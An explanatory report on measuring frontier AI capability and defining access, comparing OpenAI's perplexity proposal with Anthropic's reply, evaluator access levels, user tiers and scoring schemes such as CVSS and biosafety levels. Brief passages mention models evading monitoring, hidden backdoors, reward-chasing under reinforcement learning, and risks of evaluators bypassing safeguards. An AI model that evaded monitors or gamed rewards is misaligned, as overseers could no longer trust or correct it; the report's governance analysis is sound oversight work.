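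METR estimated in November that Anthropic's speedup was roughly twofold, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic would still be far from the common minimum. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on what was driving the speedup, so outsiders can't fully check the figure.

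Speed also doesn't show why a company is progressing faster, since it might have bought more computers. Anthropic has a more direct measure, the share of its research and development that its own model leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that this share was 26% from August 2026. Claude played some part in over 90% of the work. Speed and the share led by the model would complement each other, but companies might differ in how they decide that a model "led" a task.

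### Perplexity, a rival yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much simpler common unit. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token, and it scores well if it gave a high probability to the token that follows. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better for both. They measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

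OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that it considers transformative, and a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 looks small for such a large difference in ability. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1.

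Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

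The best argument for the proposal is that a limit on general ability would also delay dangers nobody has thought of, which a danger threshold can't describe. It would also catch improvements that a limit on computing power misses. A company that learns to train a better model with less computing could stay under a computing limit, but the model's loss would still fall. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the figure at which California's main duties begin, and that many took far less.

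Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

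His main objection is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. This stage can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

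| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki had conceded part of this. One weakness he listed, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan also argues that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. The limit could then push companies towards the kind of training most likely to produce misbehaviour.

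He also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate once something depended on it. For example, a company near a limit might train its model a little less on text resembling the test sample. This would raise loss on the sample without making the model worse at anything else.

A government would most want to compare one company with another. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so a reader can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. For example, an Anthropic score of 0.8 could not be compared with an OpenAI score of 0.8.

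A neutral tester could fix some of this by keeping its own secret text and running every company's pretrained model on it. Companies split text into tokens differently, so the tester would have to score the models per character. Even then, a model trained mostly on code would do better on code than one trained mostly on books, regardless of which was more capable. Pachocki believes developers can find fair ways to compare if they make openness the goal.

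Kaplan would combine several measures: capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. This list is better than any single number, but companies would have to agree on each item, which is the problem a common unit was supposed to solve.

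### Can a general score tell an agency who should have access?

Different thresholds mostly can't be converted into one unit. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, so they have the same pretraining loss, yet only Fable is open to everyone. No score measured before companies add safeguards could explain the difference in access or show whether it is appropriate.

A general score doesn't show what a model is good at, either. A model unusually good at chemistry and one unusually good at hacking could have the same score but need quite different access rules. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Someone setting access rules at a score of 0.70 would therefore be guessing what a model at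 that score could do.

The size of a gap between test scores also means little. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that scores can usually rank models but not show how much better one is than another. A small step that takes a model from never completing an attack to sometimes completing it could matter a great deal, while a larger step further up the scale might matter very little. A rule that tightened access by one level for every ten points would wrongly treat the size of each step as a measure of its importance.

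Much of a system's ability also comes from outside the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to the software that companies build around their models and the computing power they use to run them. They conclude that laws should cover large developers as a whole, not particular models. A vetted customer with a large budget and good tools may get much more out of a model than an ordinary subscriber does, so an agency has reason to ask about the budget and tools that come with access.

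A general score could still help an agency decide when to ask for new tests. If a company's model loss fell sharply or its capability score jumped, officials would know that earlier cyber and biology results were probably out of date and could ask for new ones before renewing anyone's access. This only requires comparing the company's score with its own earlier scores, which is already possible. The new tests would have to cover the specific abilities and the safeguards of the version each group of customers gets, because access decisions depend on both.

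## What would a common vocabulary for access contain?

In April 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to American and British government institutes and to vetted defenders. The institutes were to test the model's cyber abilities and safeguards. OpenAI described both arrangements as "access".

A common vocabulary needs one set of terms for what outside evaluators may see and another for what users may do, because the two groups need different things from a model.

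### What evaluators may see

Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of evaluator access. At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers but can't look inside. At AL2, or grey-box access, the evaluator can see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token, and can train it further on new examples. At AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights and the training data.

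Deeper access can reveal things that evaluators miss when they can only ask questions. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed these levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice requires. They divide access into three aspects: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. The disclosures cover training data, the set-up of the released product, the company's own test results and its safeguards.

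Both papers put token probabilities and further training at AL2, and full access to the model's inner workings at AL3. The table shows where they differ. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering, and its system prompt is the set of standing instructions the company gives it.

| Item | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 |
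| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 |
| A version of the model trained without refusals | AL1 | Not listed |
| The weights themselves | Not required at any level | AL3 |
| Time | At least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, more at AL3 | Not included |

Showing an evaluator the raw chain of thought and the system prompt, but nothing else from inside the model, counts as AL1 in one paper and partly AL2 in the other. The papers also differ over weights, which matters more to companies. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators study the model's inner workings through a controlled interface, without the weights leaving the company's servers. A company that agreed to "AL3" without naming the paper might find that the evaluator expected the weight files.

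For anyone reading a test report, the most serious difference is that Hurel and colleagues' levels set no minimum time for access. AL1 requires twenty business days, or four weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That evaluation would fall short of AL1 however much of the model the evaluators could see. Evaluators can run existing tests in a week, but they rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

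More of one aspect can't always make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Evaluators with only black-box access would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even if they had the whole training dataset. Charnock and colleagues also say that companies need not offer the same level on every aspect. It would therefore be better to record the three aspects separately. A government would learn far more from "Grey-box access, list of safeguards only, five business days" than from "AL2".

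Charnock and colleagues also match their levels to three terms in the Code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They expect to adjust the levels as practice changes. If most companies began letting evaluators train their models, this access would become best practice and have to move down to AL1. Reports from different years would then use the same label for different access. It would be safer to keep the levels fixed and let regulators change which one they require.

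### What evaluator access puts at risk

Companies restrict evaluators' access partly because it creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to map kinds of access against seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of it from knowledge of how the company built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the evaluation ends. An eighth column covers use of the model as a weapon, which they treat as an outcome of the others.

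The paper's summary lists six kinds of access, and a later chapter lists seven. Its matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. The table shows part of the matrix.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
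| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, "medium" means that the access helps considerably, and "low" means that it helps only a little or indirectly. If an evaluator asks to change a model's internals to remove its refusals, the developer can see from the matrix that tampering and forgotten accounts are among the main dangers. The developer could then have the evaluator work on an isolated copy, with credentials that expire automatically.

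The ratings draw on published research, reported incidents and workshops with experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. At least one missing rating looks odd. Reading the internals has no rating for access left open, but a developer would surely worry about a forgotten account that could still read its model's weights.

Adding the ratings into a single score for each kind of access would also be a mistake, and an official would do better to read each rating separately. Hurel and colleagues place asking questions among the kinds with the lowest overall risk. But if low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, asking questions scores 13, while access to tools and outside connections scores only 5 because it has just two ratings. The average rating is higher for tools and outside connections than for asking questions.

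The paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models but leaves out regulators, so its scope is narrower than a government might want. A regulator could still use the rows, because they name things that a company can grant or refuse. Google supported the project, though the paper says the views are its authors' own.

### What users may do

Under the evaluator levels, nearly every customer has black-box access, so the levels can't show differences in what a model will help each customer do. For example, a free chatbot user and a vetted security tester both type requests and read answers, but the tester may get help with an attack that the free chatbot would refuse.

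Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access for users, based on what a system is for and how much harm it could do. They treat access for auditors as a separate class that spans the upper tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, including anonymous users | Open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research and development | Users who meet registration, identity and usage conditions that tighten with capability | Open or restricted |
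| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not downloadable |

An assessor rates a system on four axes. They are its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest tier on any axis decides:

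tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

The autonomy axis has its own scale from 0 to 4. At 0, the system only answers direct requests. At 1, it uses tools with human confirmation, and at 2, it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At 3, it works for extended periods with authority to act on the outside world. At 4, it can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if it is only moderately capable.

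A tutoring system for schools, built on a mid-capability model, might work unsupervised overnight, searching the web, writing lessons, emailing pupils and updating their marks. Its capability puts it in Tier 2, and its level 3 autonomy points to Tier 3. Teaching isn't one of the high-consequence fields that Toh and Jain list, so that axis gives Tier 1. Its educational purpose also gives Tier 1 if it has passed its safety tests. The highest tier applies, max(2, 3, 1, 1) = 3, so only vetted organisations could use it.

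The developer couldn't get a lower tier by stressing that the system is for schools, because under the proposal, purpose cannot lower the tier set by capability or autonomy. Otherwise, any developer could call its model educational to get a lower tier. The developer could instead require a teacher to approve each stage of the work, which would reduce the system's autonomy to level 2 and probably move it to Tier 2. That works only while the developer hosts the model, because pupils who could download the weights could remove the approval step themselves.

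The outcome depends on reading "push towards Tier 3" as "place in Tier 3". Two assessors could disagree about that reading, so a common standard would need more precise wording.

Taking the highest rating prevents a harmless score on one axis from offsetting a dangerous score on another. An average would have given the tutor 1.75 and put it in Tier 2. But taking the highest rating also means that one mistaken rating is enough to restrict a harmless system. If a system belongs in Tier 1 on all four axes and each axis has an independent 10% chance of an inflated rating, the system has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of ending up in too high a tier.

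Toh and Jain's scheme would also change who can use today's models. Good safeguards can widen access within a tier but not lower the tier, so Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model now open to everyone, would be available only to vetted organisations. Some people would welcome that, but governments could agree on a vocabulary without first agreeing to end public access to the best models.

The boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 would also depend mainly on dangerous-capability tests, in line with the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks. Those thresholds differ, so two assessors using different companies' frameworks could put the same model in different tiers. The separate axes look more useful than the final tier for comparing policies, and the autonomy scale could go into a common record almost unchanged.

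### A specimen record

A common record of access would have to specify what companies document and in what form. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, based on work from 2024, compared eight policy frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima code. All eight emphasised documentation, and several required particular documents, but most gave little detail about the form or content.

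The record below is an illustration made for this reference, not an official form. It has ten fields, three of which have a second row for results. Each column describes one model in one tier of a company's cyber programme in early December 2026. An empty cell means the programme's pages don't include that information.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, in Daybreak Red | Claude Mythos 5.2, in Red Team Access |
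| Threshold judged crossed, and evidence | Critical for cybersecurity; safety overview of September 2026 | No cyber threshold in the voluntary policy; the previous version, Mythos 5.1, was in Tier 1 of the legal framework, according to its system card |
| Release condition | Public service, with fewer refusals for vetted organisations | Vetted users, and indirectly through the Claude Security product |
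| Who is admitted | Organisations; some individuals by exception | Organisations that do offensive security testing, with up to 75 users each |
| Checks | Review of the organisation, its security skills and its planned work | Photo ID, business details and proof of security work |
| *How often the checks fail* | | |
| Abilities unlocked | Fewer refusals in authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | Fewer refusals in offensive testing of the organisation's own systems |
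| Monitoring | Filters can still block or redirect requests; approval does not bring zero data retention | Classifiers stay on; 30 days' data retention by default, with exemptions |
| *Share of misuse caught* | | |
| Revocation | At OpenAI's sole discretion | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies |
| *Members removed* | | |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic |
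| Date of last change | | November 2026, when Mythos 5.2 joined the programme |

Most of the empty cells are for results, including the rates that officials would need to calculate an exposure factor. The two programmes look about equally strict from their rules alone.

The record doesn't show why a cell is empty. A company may never have measured how much misuse its monitoring misses, or it may know and choose not to disclose it. OpenAI deliberately withholds some information, such as the checks behind a rejection.

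*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that companies explain any evidence they leave out, because otherwise readers can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. For example, when METR tested GPT-5, it skipped certain tests for sabotage and explained that the model's limited ability to act on its own made them unnecessary. A company could follow the same rule in an access record by choosing between "not measured", "withheld" and "does not apply", and adding a sentence of explanation.

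The OpenAI date is missing because the company's help page on Daybreak shows how long ago it was updated, such as "36 minutes ago", instead of a date. An official who saved a copy couldn't tell from the page which version it was. An older version calls the programme Trusted Access for Cyber, so someone with notes from the spring might think Daybreak was a second programme. A permanent reference number for each programme would prevent this confusion.

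The date field should also record planned changes. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and an agency that has built a tool around that model needs to know before then.

Filled cells can mislead too. Both companies offer "fewer refusals", but neither says how many fewer. A tester could measure this by running the same set of, say, 200 security requests in every tier and recording how many the model completes. If one company's middle tier completed 90 and another's 160, an agency could see how much they differ. The tester would have to keep the requests secret so that companies couldn't train their models on them.

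The "who decided" field should give the role of the person responsible and name any outside body involved, because a company's name alone is not much use to an applicant who wants to appeal. For example, this field would show the US government's part in approving applicants for Anthropic's highest tier.

A company would need many such records, because a single entry for "Daybreak" would be wrong for some of its users. OpenAI's page lists 12 models and three states (no Daybreak, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red), which makes 36 combinations, some with further conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards in Blue, but a Blue user whose organisation has approval for Red can get fewer refusals.

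### Which fields should be public?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving different readers different parts of a report before the present access programmes existed. Developers would tell governments how they train and deploy their models. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards more widely, with governments, independent experts and other developers. A developer that contributed nothing would receive nothing from the others, so each would have a reason to take part.

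The proposal was a plan for sharing safety information among trusted organisations, so it wasn't written for buyers. In its biology examples, only governments receive details of the intended users and the release strategy, while experts and rival developers also receive the methods for checking who wants dangerous biological abilities. A public laboratory choosing a model today needs those methods less than it needs the details of users and release, much of which companies already publish.

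Kolt and colleagues would also let developers report some damaging information anonymously, at least to rivals and outside experts. Anonymity makes sense for an incident that everyone can learn from, but an access record has to name the company so that readers can compare it with others.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to report the risks of using models internally. They divide the report into a part suitable for a public summary and a confidential annex for regulators. The annex covers insiders who might steal or misuse a model. It would include the rough number of employees at each level of access and the number who can use versions with fewer safeguards. It is confidential because details of monitoring and staff vetting could help a malicious insider evade them.

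Approved customers pose a similar problem, since they too are allowed to use a powerful model and might abuse it. We can therefore ask here too whether publishing each field of the specimen record would help someone get around the control. That suggests dividing the fields as follows.

| Field | Public | For regulators in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and version of each released model | Models still in internal use |
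| Threshold and evidence | Threshold, result and test conditions | Test tasks and full transcripts |
| Release condition | All of it | None |
| Who is admitted | Eligible groups and rounded totals | Names of members |
| Checks | Documents required and rejection rate | Fraud signals and results of fake applications |
| Abilities unlocked | Kinds of task, and scores on shared requests | The requests themselves |
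| Monitoring | Retention period and whether staff can read requests | Detection rules and miss rates |
| Revocation | Grounds, appeal procedure and rounded totals | Individual cases |
| Who decided | Role, and any outside body involved | The reasoning behind disputed decisions |
| Date of last change | All of it | None |

A published miss rate would let buyers compare companies, but it would also show criminals which programme to try first. A broad band, such as "misses less than 10%", might be a reasonable compromise. Small totals can also identify people. If a programme has 12 members and reports one removal, the other 11 may be able to work out who it was.

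Companies have an incentive to put too much in the confidential column, since embarrassing facts can look like sensitive ones. Delaney and colleagues argue that if a regulator has the legal authority to ask for important safety information, confidentiality alone is not a good reason to refuse. That argument supports access for regulators, but it doesn't help a ministry that is only a customer. So anything an agency needs to know before it can buy a model should be public unless the company can explain how publishing it would help an attacker.

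Kolt and colleagues note that different parts of a government may need different information. A biosecurity agency, for example, could receive details about a biology programme, which a cybersecurity agency doesn't need. Giving each agency only what it needs limits the damage from a leak, but officials comparing whole companies would have to combine the information from each agency.

The confidential record should start before the public one. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. During those weeks, the correct "release condition" would have been "internal use only", and a regulator would have had good reason to want that information. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report at least every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermines their argument that internal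 use is safe.

### What a machine-readable record would add

If companies published these records in a format that software could read, a government could search them in seconds for, say, every model that foreign public bodies can use for offensive testing with less than 30 days' data retention. At present, somebody has to read each company's pages, which may change soon afterwards.

Software could also compare today's record with yesterday's and flag every difference. Companies would then find it much harder to make unannounced changes like those Zhu found in their safety frameworks. The software could also reject records with unexplained blanks before they reached a regulator.

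OpenAI already has a small piece of such a format. A program calling one of its models can request a tier's safeguards by setting `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`, though the setting doesn't grant approval. On Amazon Bedrock, the Blue tier is instead part of the model's name, `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol`, so software that checks only the setting would miss it.

Automatically collected lists can also be incomplete. OpenAI warns that its interface may omit some Daybreak models when a program requests the list of available models, so a regulator relying on that list could conclude that they don't exist. The company would have to file a complete record itself.

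A common format would not guarantee that the entries are true. Kolt and colleagues expected both accidental and deliberate misreporting, and suggested legal penalties and independent auditors. Software also would not detect a change in what an entry means if its wording stayed the same. For example, a company could retrain its filters so that a tier blocked twice as many requests, and the record would still read "fewer refusals".

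On a common reporting form, OpenAI and Anthropic could both truthfully answer "yes" to "internal use only", although they seem to mean different things by "internal use". The form should instead include the question "May approved staff use the model on systems that belong to someone else, if the owner agrees?" OpenAI would probably answer "yes", and Anthropic "only with separate approval".

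## What have other fields learned from agreeing on a scale?

Officials in other fields have also had to compare dangers and precautions. They rate software flaws from 0 to 10, sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, and share security approvals of cloud services through the US programme FedRAMP. All three save their users a great deal of work. But users often disagree about the inputs, or mistake a label that describes precautions for a measure of danger.

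### How a software flaw gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grew out of work for a US government advisory council in 2003. FIRST, a nonprofit for security response teams, has run it since 2005. An analyst scores a flaw by answering eight questions about it, turning the answers into numbers and putting them into a formula.

The table shows the official answers, under version 3.1, for a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. A specially made image in a PDF could make Chrome run an attacker's code.

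| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | A network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | Yes | 0.62 |
| Can the damage cross a security boundary ("scope")? | No | Decides which formula applies |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | All | 0.56 |
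| How much integrity is lost? | All | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | All | 0.56 |

The US government's catalogue of flaws, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), publishes the formula in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. For the Chrome flaw it gives:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, in the High band (7.0 to 8.9) and just below Critical. A similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat scores 7.8 because one answer differs. Acrobat opens a file on the user's own computer, so the attack counts as local under the official guidance and gets a value of 0.55 instead of 0.85.

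The constants in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) formulas look arbitrary, and the formula for flaws that cross a security boundary raises one term to the 15th power. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that experts sorted real flaws by severity, and mathematicians then looked for an equation that reproduced the sorting. A CVSS score therefore expresses expert opinion as a number and doesn't measure damage.

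The formula reproduces that opinion well. Mell and colleagues asked twelve of the system's maintainers to rank 66 common combinations of answers. On average, the formula's scores were only 0.13 points from the nearest scores that fit their combined ranking. If the scores are unreliable, the likely cause is the answers analysts put in.

### Do analysts give the same answers?

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) with 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person scored four flaws from short written descriptions. The researchers studied the three of CVSS's eight questions that experienced users had told them caused the most arguments.

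| Flaw | Question | Official answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome PDF flaw | Where can the attack come from? | A network | About 70% |
| Acrobat PDF flaw | Where can the attack come from? | The local machine | About 60% |
| Interception of a banking app's connection | Where can the attack come from? | A network | About 60% |
| Malicious code in a link that the victim must click | Does a user have to do something? | Yes | 76% |
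| Malicious code stored on a page that the victim visits | Does a user have to do something? | Yes | 58% |

Participants did worst on the question about scope. For each of five flaws, about 60% of them answered that the damage stayed inside the security boundary, but the official answer was different for two of the five. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting ten coin tosses. Getting only this question wrong for the Chrome flaw would raise its score from 8.8 to 9.6, making it Critical.

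Nine of the ten combinations of flaw and question scored below 0.4 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again without being given any new facts, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings changed.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because it used the hardest questions and analysts usually have more information about a flaw than a short description provides. It also did not test highly trained scorers, since only 11 participants had taken the official course for version 3.1 and about 30% had never read the official documents. People who consulted those documents while scoring did better, but years of experience made no measurable difference.

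Organisations disagree in practice too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) examined 43,997 flaws scored by both the NVD and the organisation that registered them. The two scores differed for 26,931 flaws, or 61%.

Some of these differences are legitimate. One supplier may ship a program with a protective feature switched on, which makes a flaw harder to exploit in that supplier's version. Similarly, two evaluators could rate an AI model differently and both be right if only one tested it with its safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues also found that agreement had improved since 2025.

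Agreement between scorers will soon be harder to check. The number of reported flaws grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April, NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the NVD, stopped routinely adding its own score to flaws that the registering organisation had already scored. Fewer disagreements will be visible, but only because fewer flaws will have two scores to compare.

### Components before the headline number

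Even analysts who agree on a score need to know what it is based on. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a server's data and one that lets anyone crash the server can both score 7.5. An intelligence agency would probably fix the first flaw sooner, while an emergency call centre might worry more about the second.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the answers behind it. Scores should also carry a label showing what they take into account. "CVSS-B" covers only the flaw itself, while "CVSS-BTE" also covers current threats and the user's own systems. Version 4.0 replaced the troublesome scope question with separate questions about damage to the flawed system and to other systems. It also distinguishes between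 users who only visit a page and users who must click something.

A severity score doesn't show how likely an attack is. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems, including one that estimates the probability of exploitation, and found that they agreed no more than they would by chance. This is not surprising, since the systems measure different things, but it is a good reason not to substitute one for another.

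Governments could make the same mistake with the specimen record of AI access if they reduced it to a "strictness score" before defining its fields. They should first have several officials each fill it in using the same company documents, without consulting one another. This test would take little effort and would show which fields needed better instructions. Even if two officials had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of the ten fields, independently of the other fields, they would agree on the whole record only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

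### Biosafety levels describe the laboratory

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and describe the precautions a laboratory takes with organisms. At level 1, staff usually work on open benches with well-understood organisms that don't consistently make healthy adults ill, according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*. Staff still need training and supervision by a scientist. Higher levels add stricter procedures, safety equipment and building features, up to the sealed laboratories of level 4.

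The levels let a scientist know roughly what practices and equipment to expect in an unfamiliar laboratory. A separate scale, called risk groups, rates the organisms themselves, also from 1 to 4. A Group 3 organism doesn't always need a level 3 laboratory, although the matching numbers make that easy to assume. The University of Illinois warns in its guidance that the two scales correlate but are not equivalent, and that a risk assessment has to connect them.

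Suppose two laboratories work with the same bacterium. One examines a few sealed samples, while the other grows litres of it and uses machines that can throw fine droplets into the air. The bacterium's risk group is the same in both, but the second laboratory may need stricter containment. The World Health Organization explains in a draft of its laboratory manual that risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. It blames earlier editions for the mistaken belief that risk groups translate directly into biosafety levels.

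The risk groups aren't quite uniform either. The Illinois guidance gives both the American and WHO definitions of Group 1. The American definition covers organisms not associated with disease in healthy adult humans, while the WHO's covers organisms unlikely to cause human or animal disease. A microbe that sickened cattle but not people would fit only the American definition.

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels. In the first version, each level linked a capability threshold to stricter measures, so one label covered both how dangerous a model was and how well the company protected it. By October 2024, Anthropic was defining its AI Safety Level Standards as sets of safety measures, which is closer to how biosafety levels work.

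The separation is useful when a company strengthens its safeguards only as a precaution, because a label that covers only the safeguards is still accurate.

The comparison with biology breaks down because a laboratory chooses its procedures and supervises the people who carry them out, while an AI company gives a model to customers who choose the tasks and connect their own tools. Biosafety also mainly protects staff and the public from accidents, whereas an access programme must deal with people who gain access and then deliberately do harm.

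### FedRAMP and the reuse of approvals

A US federal agency that wants to use a cloud service, such as online storage, must first decide whether the service is secure enough. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has let agencies share much of this work. An independent assessor checks the service against common requirements, and other agencies can use the evidence when they make their own decisions.

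FedRAMP traditionally had three impact levels: Low, Moderate and High. They reflected how much damage an agency would suffer if someone stole or altered its data, or if the service failed. A public events calendar might need only Low, while police records might need High.

A 2022 law told agencies to lean towards accepting existing authorisations, but they may still ask for more if one doesn't meet their needs. In Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025), the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, described the remaining obstacle as partly cultural: "We need to trust one another."

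Agencies have used FedRAMP more over time. According to *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, authorisations at 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, but 15 of the agencies didn't always use the programme. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the total had risen by about another 60% by April 2023, but some agencies were still using services that FedRAMP had not authorised.

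FedRAMP authorisation was expensive for suppliers. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) reports that 13 cloud companies each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million on their first authorisation, or about $950,000 on average. These figures are only a rough guide, because the auditors found that estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions and that actual costs were unclear.

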